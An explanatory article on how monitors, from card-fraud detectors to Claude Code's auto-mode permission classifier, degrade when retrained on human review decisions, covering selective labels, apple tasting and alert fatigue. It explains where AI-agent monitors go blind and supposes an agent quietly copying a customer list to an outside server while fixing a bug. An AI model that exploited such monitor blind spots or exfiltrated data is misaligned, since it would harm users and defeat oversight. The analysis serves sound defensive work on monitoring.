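# Feedback loops when monitors of AI agents are retrained on human review decisions

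## How a monitor learns from the people who review its alerts

A monitor is an automated detector that scores a stream of events and flags some of them. Banks run monitors on card payments, security teams run them on network traffic, and software companies now run them on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services. Each flagged event is an alert. A reviewer examines the alert and either confirms the event as harmful or dismisses it as benign. This review decision becomes the event's label in the training data. The operator uses the accumulated labels to build the next version of the monitor, which then selects the next alerts.

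Retraining a monitor on review decisions creates a feedback loop, because people review the cases it flags and their verdicts then determine what it flags later. Fraud departments depend on this loop to keep up with new kinds of fraud. The loop can also unintentionally make a monitor worse at catching some things, since its alerts partly determine what data it is trained on.

### A card payment

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes the controls a card payment passes through, modelled on the system their industrial partner uses. Basic checks cover the card's status, balance and spending limit, and hand-written if-then rules deny payments that look plainly fraudulent. In an invented example, a payment of 240 euros to an online electronics shop at two in the morning, on the card of somebody who mostly buys groceries, clears both, so the system authorises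 it. The system then adds what it holds on the cardholder (average spending, number of purchases that day, location of the last few), and a classifier trained on past payments uses all of this to estimate the probability of fraud, say 0.83.

Whether 0.83 produces an alert depends on the day's other payments. Investigators can check only a few cases, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues define the alerts of day $t$ as the $k$ riskiest:

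$$A_t = \{x \in T_t : r_t(x) \le k\}$$

Here $T_t$ is the set of payments authorised that day and $r_t(x)$ is the rank of payment $x$, counting from the most suspicious. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) sets $k$ at 100 for the payment company Worldline, for reasons of cost and work organisation. About 0.2% of the payments in its data were fraudulent. Other systems send analysts every payment that scores above a fixed threshold. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating fraud investigations, describes this and adds that real systems also send analysts a random selection of payments, whatever their score.

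Suppose the electronics purchase ranks 37th. An investigator opens it and phones the cardholder. If the cardholder denies making the purchase, the investigator labels it fraudulent, blocks the card and checks its other recent payments, so one alert can yield several labels. If the cardholder says it was a birthday present, the investigator labels it genuine. Nobody phones about the payment that ranks 101st. It may get a label later if the cardholder disputes the charge. Otherwise, the system counts it as genuine after enough time, such as a month.

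Retraining usually happens once, at the end of the day, when enough decisions have come in. Carcillo and colleagues describe the cycle as a short algorithm: train a classifier, score the new day's payments, select the riskiest, have investigators label them, add those cases to the training set, and repeat. A more elaborate version uses two classifiers, one trained on old payments whose labels have had time to settle and the other on recent review decisions. The final score is a weighted average of the two. If the electronics purchase came back "genuine", a similar one may score lower the next day and rank 140th, too low to get a phone call.

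*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how an anti-fraud department works, drawing on industry experience at the travel site Booking.com. It reports no measurements of its own. In the department it describes, a decision system combines the model's output with rules that investigators have written. The system then either acts automatically, for instance by blocking the request or asking for extra verification, or opens an investigation. Investigators also pick up cases from customer complaints, and some labels come from outside, such as fraud notices from card issuers, which can take weeks to arrive. Investigators therefore shape the system through both the labels they assign and the rules they write. Automatically blocking a payment leaves the department with only a suspicion of fraud, because the payment never goes through and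 no cardholder can report it afterwards.

The reviewer doesn't have to be a professional. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes newer systems that check very risky payments with the cardholder instead of an investigator, for instance by text message.

### An agent's shell command

With a coding agent, the user is often the reviewer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the user to approve or deny a command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a language-model classifier makes most of these permission decisions.

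In another invented case, the agent has finished a test run and proposes a shell command that copies the report to the company's cloud storage. Claude Code first compares the command with the user's standing permission rules. None matches, so the command goes to the classifier together with the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose and the output of its tools so that neither can influence the decision. A fast first stage answers block or allow and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons through the same material only if the first stage blocks. By default the classifier trusts only the working directory and the repository's configured remotes, so it treats the storage bucket as an outside destination and blocks the upload. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another approach. After three refusals in a row,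 or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

Designs differ in what information they give the monitor. The approver in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) also receives truncated tool outputs and a report of the command's effects. It returns a verdict of ALLOW or BLOCK, along with a confidence.

Claude Code records the blocked upload in a list of recent denials, where the user finds it and judges the block a false alarm. Anthropic's configuration guide gives three remedies: let the agent try once more, write a rule that lets the command run without review, or describe the destination as trusted in a settings file that the classifier reads. The user chooses the last. From then on, the classifier has one less reason to block any upload to that bucket, whether a test report or a customer database, even though its weights haven't changed.

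Developers can also use human decisions to tune a monitor. Anthropic built a test set of 52 dangerous actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, then tuned the classifier's first stage against it.

### Four forms of retraining

Retraining covers any update that draws on past decisions. In its familiar form, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are its numerical parameters, so that the scores fit the labels better. This also changes the scores of similar cases in ways that nobody has specified, and investigators cannot correct the result by hand.

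Moving a threshold leaves the scores alone and changes the cut-off. Tax and colleagues recommend choosing it by cost. If $p$ is the probability that a case is harmful, $c_F$ the cost of a false alert and $c_M$ the cost of a miss, flagging is worthwhile when $p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_F$, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

If a false alert costs 5 euros and a missed fraud costs 200, to take illustrative figures, the cut-off is about 2.4%. Review decisions change $p$, the estimated probability of fraud. If reviewers dismiss 99 out of 100 alerts in some band of scores, recalibration sets $p$ to 1% there, which puts the whole band below the cut-off.

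A suppression rule stops a given kind of alert from appearing at all. In Claude Code, narrow permission rules apply before the classifier does, so a matching command never reaches it. Anthropic warns in its guide that this can let through a destructive argument, such as a script path that the rule's author did not foresee. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one permission rule for shell commands, and most of those users had rules broad enough to permit nearly anything. Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside while it runs. Fraud investigators do something similar when they delete a scoring rule that raises too many false alerts.

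In the last form, the operator edits the monitor's instructions or adds examples, which is possible only where the monitor is a language model that reads its policy as prose. In its guide, Anthropic advises users to add an exception when the classifier "repeatedly flags a routine pattern". If the user still hasn't described a trusted environment after several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft a description. The draft is based partly on the hosts, buckets and command names from recent sessions, so past traffic helps define what counts as normal.

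Edits of this kind can change a monitor's behavior a lot. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) added examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules without changing the models' weights. One model, Jev 1.14, then caught 98.2% of the hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions, down from 77. On a separate set of new scenarios, its catch rate rose from 84.6% to 95.6%. Beno works for the company that sells the policy engine, the actions were synthetic, and language models wrote the examples from a rulebook rather than from review decisions. The experiment therefore measures how strongly the wording affects a monitor, but not what happens when the edits come from users who are tired of being interrupted.

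All four forms can produce the same loop. Write $M_t$ for the current monitor, $d(x)$ for the review decision on case $x$, and $U$ for whichever kind of update the operator applies:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, R_t), \qquad R_t = \{(x, d(x)) : M_t \text{ flags } x\}$$

If $U$ adds a suppression rule, an operator can read the rule and delete it, which nobody can do with a shift in a million weights. Whatever the choice of $U$, $R_t$ contains decisions only on what the current monitor flagged. Once an update stops the monitor from flagging some kind of case, reviewers stop making decisions about it, and the operator needs evidence from elsewhere to find out whether the update was a mistake. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for labels that depend on an earlier selection in this way.

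### Recall, precision and the base rate

Four counts describe how a monitor performs: true alerts ($TP$), false alerts ($FP$), harmful cases it missed ($FN$) and benign cases it rightly passed over ($TN$). With $N$ cases in all,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP},$$

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{TP+FN}{N}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

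Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of alerts that are really harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, links the two. Writing $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose an agent platform logs 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 90 out of roughly 4,090, or 2.2%, so a reviewer goes through about 44 false alerts for every true one.

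The false-positive rate in this example is realistic, since Anthropic measured 0.4% for its full classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. The base rate of one in ten thousand is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it. At the 0.2% base rate that Carcillo and colleagues report for card payments, the same monitor's precision would be about 31%.

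Recall also hides something that precision arithmetic cannot bring out. Novel behaviour is a harmful kind of behaviour that is absent, or almost absent, from the monitor's training data. If a share $\nu$ of the harmful cases is novel, then

$$\text{recall} = (1-\nu)\, r_{\text{known}} + \nu\, r_{\text{novel}}.$$

If 5 of the 100 harmful actions are novel, a monitor that flags 90 of the 95 familiar ones and none of the novel ones still has 90% recall.

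### Why organisations retrain at all

In fraud work, a monitor that is never retrained would avoid the feedback loop but would quickly fail. Tax and colleagues describe how fraudsters keep changing their failed attempts until one succeeds. Honest customers' behavior also changes, with the seasons or when the site is redesigned. Detectors that only look for unusual cases need no labels, but each new release of the platform can set off a burst of unusual but harmless activity. Tax and colleagues also note that models trained on labels often do better in industry use, especially against attacks already under way when the model was trained.

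Reviewers also cost money. At 100 reviews a day, the 4,090 alerts in the worked example would occupy a team for 41 days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators who see too many false alerts may start to ignore the rest. This puts pressure on the operator to raise precision. Permission prompts also interrupt an agent's user, usually for nothing. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts.

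### Where error enters

The choice of which cases to review can introduce error. If people review only the 100 top-ranked payments, they don't see the one ranked 101st. Commands that match a permission rule also skip review. The review decisions therefore don't include any mistakes the monitor made on these cases.

Reviewers can make mistakes because they are hurried, badly informed or worn down by false alerts (alert fatigue). In an experiment that Anthropic ran through a research vendor, each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. They were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so the figure may not apply to people guarding their own projects.

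Error can also enter after the review, when somebody interprets the decision. A user who lets a blocked command run may consider that kind of command safe, or may only have wanted it once. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the danger but then treated an earlier approval or a vague request as permitting more than it did. The meaning of a recorded decision can also change over the years while the behaviour stays the same, which is known as label drift. Card systems label a payment as genuine if nobody reports it, so a fraud that the cardholder never notices goes into the training set with the wrong label.

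## Why unflagged cases leave no label

After a day's reviews, an operator has verdicts on the alerts but not on the other cases, which are usually almost all of the traffic. Before retraining, the operator must either give those cases a default label or leave them out of the training data. Both choices can hide harmful behaviour that the monitor missed, but in different ways.

Each case has recorded features $x$, a true label $y$ (1 if the case is harmful, 0 if it is benign) and an indicator $s$ (1 if anybody reviewed it, 0 if not). The operator learns $y$ from review only when $s=1$. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising this problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians knew it decades earlier as verification bias. If doctors order the definitive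 test for only some patients, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong.

A monitor's measured recall can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 100 harmful cases, reviewers confirm all 60, and the operator counts everything else as benign. Recall measured on those labels is 100%, but the monitor's true recall is 60%.

### Counting unreviewed cases as benign

With benign as the default, the recorded label is $\tilde y = s\,y$, which is also how *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes it. A case gets the label "harmful" only if it is harmful and somebody reviewed it. Assuming that reviewers make no mistakes,

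$$P(\tilde y=1\mid x)=P(y=1\mid x)\,P(s=1\mid x,\,y=1).$$

If the choice of cases for review depends only on the recorded features, this simplifies to

$$P(\tilde y=1\mid x)=P(y=1\mid x)\,P(s=1\mid x).$$

A model trained on these labels therefore estimates the chance that a case is harmful and that somebody checked it. Some invented figures show how far this can be from the truth:

| Kind of payment | Truly fraudulent | Reviewed | Probability the model learns |
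|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scheme | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| New scheme, seldom flagged | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| New scheme, never flagged | 60% | 0% | 0% |

At the 2.4% cut-off from the earlier cost example, neither new scheme would raise an alert. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it only narrows the model's uncertainty around the wrong number.

Researchers call this setting learning from positive and unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that it is hard because a case without a label may be truly negative or may be a positive that nobody selected. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results.

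Treating unlabelled cases as harmless does little damage under some conditions. If every harmful case has the same chance $c$ of getting a label, the probabilities the monitor learns are $c$ times their true values. They still rank the cases correctly, and dividing by $c$ corrects them. Bekker and Davis show that the ranking also stays correct if a harmful case's chance of getting a label rises with its true probability of being harmful.

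Either condition may fail for a monitor. The chance of review rises with the monitor's score, which can be low for a behaviour that is new but very dangerous. In the table, the seldom-flagged scheme is twice as likely to be fraudulent as the familiar one, yet the model ranks it far lower.

### Leaving unreviewed cases out

An operator who trains only on reviewed cases estimates $P(y=1\mid x, s=1)$. If selection depends only on $x$, this equals $P(y=1\mid x)$, so the bias in the formula above disappears for values of $x$ where cases have been reviewed.

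Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, worked out which learning methods benefit. She took the public Adult dataset and made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. With logistic regression, which models $P(y\mid x)$ directly, the extra error from this bias shrank as the sample grew. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent once the label is known, got worse as the biased sample grew. With a soft-margin support vector machine, the extra error remained.

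Even the favourable result requires $P(s=1\mid x)$ to be above zero for every $x$. Zadrozny's biased samples still included people over 30, although they were rare. When investigators see only the top 100 payments, a payment that always ranks lower has no chance of review, so more days of reviewing provide no evidence about it.

The model will still give such payments a score. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes what a model learns about cases without observed outcomes as extrapolation, which may be wrong. Suppose fraud becomes more common among flagged payments as the amount rises. A model fitted to those payments may rate a 2-euro payment as almost certainly safe. If thieves then test stolen cards with 2-euro payments, there will be no labelled cases to reveal the error.

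Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents. Zadrozny's version weights each reviewed case by

$$w(x)=\frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1\mid x)}.$$

If each reviewed case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of review, a case that had a 1% chance counts ten times as much as one that had a 10% chance. Cases that had no chance of review are missing from the sample, so they cannot be weighted.

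### When the reviewer knew more than the record

Selection for review can depend on things that only the reviewer saw, as well as on recorded features. For example, 1,000 alerts might look identical in the record, though 50 are fraudulent. An investigator with time for 100 phone calls picks the orders with odd delivery notes, which the system doesn't store as a feature, and finds 30 of the frauds.

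The true fraud rate for these alerts is 5%. A model trained only on the phone calls estimates 30%, and one that counts the other 900 alerts as benign estimates 3%. Multiplying the fraud rate by the review rate gives 0.5%, which is too low because it doesn't account for the investigator's skill at picking out frauds.

Zadrozny concludes that, under this kind of selection, the mapping from features to labels cannot be learned unless the missing information is available for all cases, including the unselected ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* considers a judge who sees more than the recorded data. For specific loss functions, the paper can narrow the answer to a range. To get a single answer, it has to assume that the recorded features account for the selection and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

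Differences between reviewers can help in inferring missing labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a case gets a label but not the truth about the case. If a strict and a lenient investigator receive similar alerts, the extra cases that the strict one pursues give some information about the ones that the lenient one drops. But the paper calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. The method also doesn't help with payments that the monitor sends to neither investigator.

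Anthropic's test set of 52 dangerous agent actions also depends on what people noticed, because it includes only actions that someone refused or flagged.

### Investigators' labels and delayed labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how selective labels affect a classifier on real card payments. They call the loop between classifier and investigators the "alert-feedback interaction". Payments on cards that nobody checked get their labels only after a delay, either from disputes or by default. The researchers set this delay at seven days in most experiments.

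The investigators' labels are recent and include many frauds, but they come only from cards that the classifier had flagged. The delayed labels cover every payment, but they are out of date and almost all of them are "genuine". If an operator pools the two sets, the delayed labels outweigh the investigators'. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained two random forests (classifiers that each combine many decision trees), one on 15 days of investigators' labels and the other on 8 days of delayed labels, and gave them equal weight.

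The payments were made online by European cardholders. One dataset covers 21.8 million payments over 136 days in 2013 and early 2014, and the other covers 54.8 million over 296 days in 2014–15. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. The larger dataset averages roughly 185,000 payments a day, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

| Labels used for training | Alert precision, 2013 | Alert precision, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
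|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, separate classifiers | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Both kinds, pooled | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Every recent label at once (unrealistic) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment, so it reflects the ranking of all payments and not just the top few. Keeping the labels apart raised alert precision from 0.61 to 0.77 in the larger dataset and from 0.54 to 0.75 in the smaller one. When fraudulent cards were counted instead of payments, precision rose from 0.25 to 0.37 and from 0.22 to 0.35. Training a separate forest on each day of delayed labels produced a similar gain. Results varied a lot from day to day, largely because the number of frauds varied, but the differences between methods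 were statistically significant. Overlapping training periods may affect those significance tests.

The AUC column shows the effect of selection. The classifier trained only on the investigators' labels comes second on alert precision but last on AUC, which measures how well it ranks all payments. It has learned to tell frauds from other suspicious-looking payments but is much less reliable on ordinary ones. A fraud department that tracks only alert precision would not notice this weakness.

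None of these measures shows whether the system catches novel fraud. A confirmed alert counts the same whether the scheme is new or old, and a fraud that nobody noticed would count as a genuine payment in the test data too. The closest test of novelty used ten artificial streams, each joining two non-consecutive months so that the payments changed abruptly in the middle. After the change, card precision fell by 7.7% with the combined system and by 12.5% with delayed labels alone. Fresh labels from investigators evidently help a monitor keep up, at least when investigators still see some of the changed fraud.

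Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by weighting, much as Zadrozny recommends, but alert precision for the classifier trained on investigators' labels dropped from 0.73 to 0.68 in the larger dataset and from 0.73 to 0.59 in the smaller. Part of the drop may come from the different type of random forest they needed for weighted data. Their explanation is that the riskiest payments are also the most likely to be reviewed, so the weights reduce the influence of the cases from which the classifier learns most about fraud. Weighting did correct the bias when they instead drew the training payments at random from those above 500 euros.

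Checking more payments helped. In the 2013 data, with a 15-day delay, the combined system found 40% of the fraudulent cards it could have found with 100 checks a day, and 48% with 300. The researchers expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments chosen for their information value, since each one would take the place of a payment that looks riskier.

### Harms that somebody reports

A cardholder's dispute is valuable because it doesn't depend on the monitor's score. Let $a$ be the chance that investigators review a fraudulent payment and $b$ the chance that the cardholder reports it. If the two are independent, the probability of a "fraud" label is

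$$P(\tilde y=1\mid x)=P(y=1\mid x)\,\bigl[1-(1-a)(1-b)\bigr].$$

When the monitor never flags a scheme, $a=0$ and the right-hand side becomes $b\,P(y=1\mid x)$. If cardholders report 70% of such frauds, the learned probability for the never-flagged scheme in the first table is 42% instead of zero, and retraining brings the scheme back above the cut-off.

However, disputes are only partly independent evidence. Cardholders differ in how often they read their statements, and a small charge from a familiar-sounding shop is easy to overlook, so $b$ is itself a form of selection. Disputes also come late, so a new scheme can run for weeks before the classifier has any label for it.

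For AI agents, $b$ varies widely between harms. If a coding agent deletes a user's working directory, the user will probably notice within minutes. If the agent copies a customer list to an outside server while fixing the bug it was asked to fix, the user gets working code and has no reason to complain. Training data built from user reports would then contain many deletions and hardly any leaks of this kind. Money laundering poses a similar problem because there is no cardholder to report it.

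### Always investigating the likeliest cases

When nobody reports the harm, the operator learns only from the cases it chooses to investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study this choice for insurers, who typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. They ask whether this strategy is consistent, meaning that an insurer who kept using it forever would eventually learn the truth.

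Revelas and colleagues model the probability that a claim with characteristics $x$ is fraudulent as $g(x'\theta)$, where the weights $\theta$ are unknown and $g$ is an increasing function such as the logistic curve. The insurer starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$, chooses a claim to investigate, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and then chooses the next claim. They prove that the updating formula is the same as for claims drawn at random, provided that the choice of claim depends only on past observations. The formula for the maximum-likelihood estimate is also the same. Even with correct calculations, the insurer can still go wrong if the investigated claims are too alike to reveal $\theta$.

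Their simulation shows how this happens. Each claim has two characteristics, both between 0 and 1, and the true weights are 1 and 1. The insurer starts with a guess of 2 and 1 and always investigates the claim it considers most likely to be fraudulent. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, that claim always had both characteristics at their maximum. Such claims reveal only the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit them as well as the true weights do. Both give a fraud probability of 88%. But for a claim with the first characteristic at 0 and the second at 1, the wrong weights give 62% instead of 73%. The insurer never corrects this error because it never investigates such claims.

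Revelas and colleagues propose a randomised rule that draws claims with probability proportional to their predicted probability of fraud, $\hat p_j$. For a batch of claims,

$$P(\text{investigate claim } j)=\frac{\hat p_j}{\sum_i \hat p_i}.$$

Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims and picks it at random, weighting each claim by its predicted chance of fraud. The predictions are 30% for one claim, 20% for another and 5% for each of the other eight. The top claim has a one-in-three chance of selection, and each of the bottom eight has about a one-in-eighteen chance. If the predictions are right, the insurer finds fraud 17% of the time, compared with 30% if it always investigates the top claim. The eight unlikely claims together receive 44% of the investigations. In a stream with thousands of low-scoring cases for every high-scoring one, exploration could take up most of the reviewers'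 time.

In the simulation, the randomised rule picked varied claims and its estimates settled on the true weights. Revelas and colleagues prove that a strategy is consistent if the infinite sequence of claims it investigates is enough to recover $\theta$. They conjecture that sufficient variety among the claims guarantees this, but leave a proof that the randomised rule is consistent to future work. They used no real claims, because a fair comparison would need a sample investigated at random. The simulated insurer also knows the correct form of the model, and fraud never changes. The simulation shows that the usual rule can get stuck even under these favourable conditions, but it doesn't measure how quickly randomisation would find a new kind of fraud.

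### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied the same dilemma since the 1990s under the name "apple tasting". Helmbold, Littlestone and Long set it out in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* and in a longer version, *Apple tasting* (2000). *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes a packing-plant worker who tries to spot bad apples by their looks. Tasting an apple shows whether it is bad, but nobody can sell it afterwards, and the worker learns nothing about the apples that they let pass. The paper gives card-fraud investigation as another example.

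Formally, cases arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts 1 (harmful) or 0 (benign) for each. It sees the true label only after predicting 1. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner that predicts 0 records a star in its history in place of the label.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much missing labels can hinder learning. Out of infinitely many kinds of case, exactly one is harmful, and the learner doesn't know which. If it saw every label, it could predict "benign" until its first mistake and then know the answer. If it sees labels only for the cases it flags, it never finds out that it made the mistake. In the reverse problem, where every kind is harmful except one, a learner that starts by flagging everything needs only one mistake to find the benign kind, because a false alert always comes with a label.

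To find the harmful kind, the learner has to flag some cases that it believes to be benign. Suppose it does so with probability $q$ over $T$ cases. This costs about $qT$ false alerts, and if the harmful kind keeps recurring, about $1/q$ instances get through before a check lands on one. The total number of mistakes is about

$$qT+\frac{1}{q},$$

which is smallest at $q=1/\sqrt T$, where it equals $2\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 cases, this means checking 1% of the apparently benign ones, with around 100 false alerts and up to about 100 misses. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long proved a general version. If a learner with full feedback makes at most $M_+$ false alerts and $M_-$ misses, a randomised learner with one-sided feedback can keep its expected mistakes to $M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$. For the single harmful kind, Raman and colleagues show that no learner can avoid growth in proportion to $\sqrt T$ in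 the worst case.

The checks on apparently benign cases can be chosen without randomness. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) constructed a deterministic learner whose mistakes grow only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$. The checks can also fall mostly on cases where the learner is uncertain. Grant and Leslie do this with Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible set of weights from its current beliefs and acts as if they were true. They prove a guarantee for this method and report good results on simulated data.

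Revelas and colleagues found Thompson sampling slow to learn low fraud probabilities, but their version split the claims into 50 groups and learned about each group only from its own claims. Grant and Leslie's version uses the same weights for all cases.

Apple-tasting theory usually lets the learner flag any number of cases, but investigators have a fixed number of hours. For the 54.8 million payments in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' larger dataset, the simple calculation above gives one exploratory check per 7,400 payments, or 25 a day. Those checks would use a quarter of the investigators' capacity. Even so, a recurring scheme would get through about 7,400 times on average before a check caught it, unless a cardholder complained first. If a miss costs 40 times as much as a false alert, as in the earlier example of 200 euros against 5, the best rate rises to about 158 checks a day, which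 is more than the investigators could do even if they ignored every alert.

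## How alert overload changes reviewers' decisions

Even reviewed cases can get wrong labels. A security analyst who has dismissed two hundred false alerts in one morning may also dismiss a real attack, which then enters the training data labeled as harmless. People usually blame such mistakes on alert fatigue, the decline in reviewers' attention or accuracy when they face many alerts, most of them false. The term covers at least four effects, which damage the training data in different ways.

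| Effect | What the reviewer does | Damage to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Skips alerts, closes them in bulk or decides in a hurry | Skipped alerts get no label, or "benign" by default; hurried verdicts err in both directions |
| Declining vigilance | Loses concentration during a long run of harmless alerts | Harmful alerts get the label "benign" |
| Learned distrust | Stops believing a type of alarm that is usually false | Harmful alerts of that type get the label "benign" |
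| Deference to the score | Adopts the monitor's rating without checking it | Low-scoring harmful alerts become "benign", and high-scoring benign ones become "harmful" |

### Too little time per alert

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its security operations center, which watches for attacks, has nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If all nine had spent eight hours a day only on alerts, they would have had between 2 and 11 seconds for each one. Since 2020 the centre has handled some of the alerts automatically.

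Only about 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a true attack, which Yang and colleagues define as a successful compromise. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", meaning correct alarms about activity with a legitimate business reason. The 0.01% is a share of alerts, and a single attack can produce many of them. One hijacked database server set off about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 concerned the same kind of login attempt. Four of the eleven successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts. These figures come from a single research centre with an unusually open network, so other teams may see a different mix.

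Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite the 0.01% figure in a survey of 119 publications and propose three formal measures of fatigue:

$$\text{uninvestigated rate} = \frac{\text{alerts with no decision}}{\text{all alerts}}$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{benign alerts the analyst marks malicious}}{\text{all benign alerts}}$$

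$$\Delta Q(t) = Q(0) - Q(t)$$

Here $Q(t)$ is the analyst's accuracy after $t$ hours of a shift, so $\Delta Q$ is the accuracy lost since the start. In their definition, alert fatigue begins when at least one of these exceeds a limit the site chose.

An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would do perfectly on all three measures. The analyst would decide every alert, mark no benign alert as malicious and, with 0.01% of alerts harmful, stay 99.99% accurate from the first hour to the last. An operator who retrains on these decisions also needs to know the reviewers' miss rate, the share of harmful alerts they mark as benign. This is harder to measure because the operator must know which dismissed alerts were harmful.

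### Why rare harm pushes reviewers towards "benign"

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons for a wrong verdict. The reviewer may be unable to tell harmful alerts from benign ones (sensitivity), or may require too much or too little evidence before calling an alert harmful (the decision criterion).

In the standard model, each alert gives the reviewer some amount of evidence $e$. For benign alerts, $e$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful alerts, the mean is $d'$ instead, so $d'$ measures sensitivity. The reviewer confirms an alert when $e$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

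$$P(\text{confirm}\mid\text{harmful}) = \Phi(d'-\lambda), \qquad P(\text{confirm}\mid\text{benign}) = \Phi(-\lambda).$$

Researchers usually report the criterion as $\lambda - d'/2$, the distance from the midpoint between the two distributions. A positive value means the reviewer leans towards "benign".

If a share $\pi_A$ of the alerts is harmful, a false confirmation costs $c_F$ and a miss costs $c_M$, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

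$$\lambda = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi_A}{\pi_A}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_M}\right).$$

As harm becomes rarer, $\pi_A$ falls and the threshold rises, although $d'$ stays the same.

The agent platform from the earlier worked example had 90 harmful alerts and about 4,000 benign ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that three reviewers with the same sensitivity, $d'=2$, each go through all of them:

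| Reviewer's assumptions | Harmful alerts confirmed, of 90 | Benign alerts confirmed, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all alerts are harmful; both errors cost the same | 76 | 635 |
| 2.2% of alerts are harmful; both errors cost the same | 17 | 8 |
| 2.2% of alerts are harmful; a miss costs 40 times as much | 75 | 585 |

The reviewer who knows how rare harm is and treats both errors alike is right about 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the one who expects half the alerts to be harmful. If a reviewer drifted from the second attitude to the first over a shift, $\Delta Q$ would show an improvement, even though 73 of the 90 harmful alerts would now enter the training data as benign. A reviewer who knows how rare harm is but treats a miss as worse than a false alarm would label most of those 73 correctly, but almost nine in ten of the "harmful" labels would be wrong. No threshold gives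 clean labels at this level of sensitivity, so the reviewer would need better evidence about each alert, such as from a phone call to the cardholder.

### Experiments on rare targets

Psychologists have tested the effect of rarity by asking people to find target objects in cluttered images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, from Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

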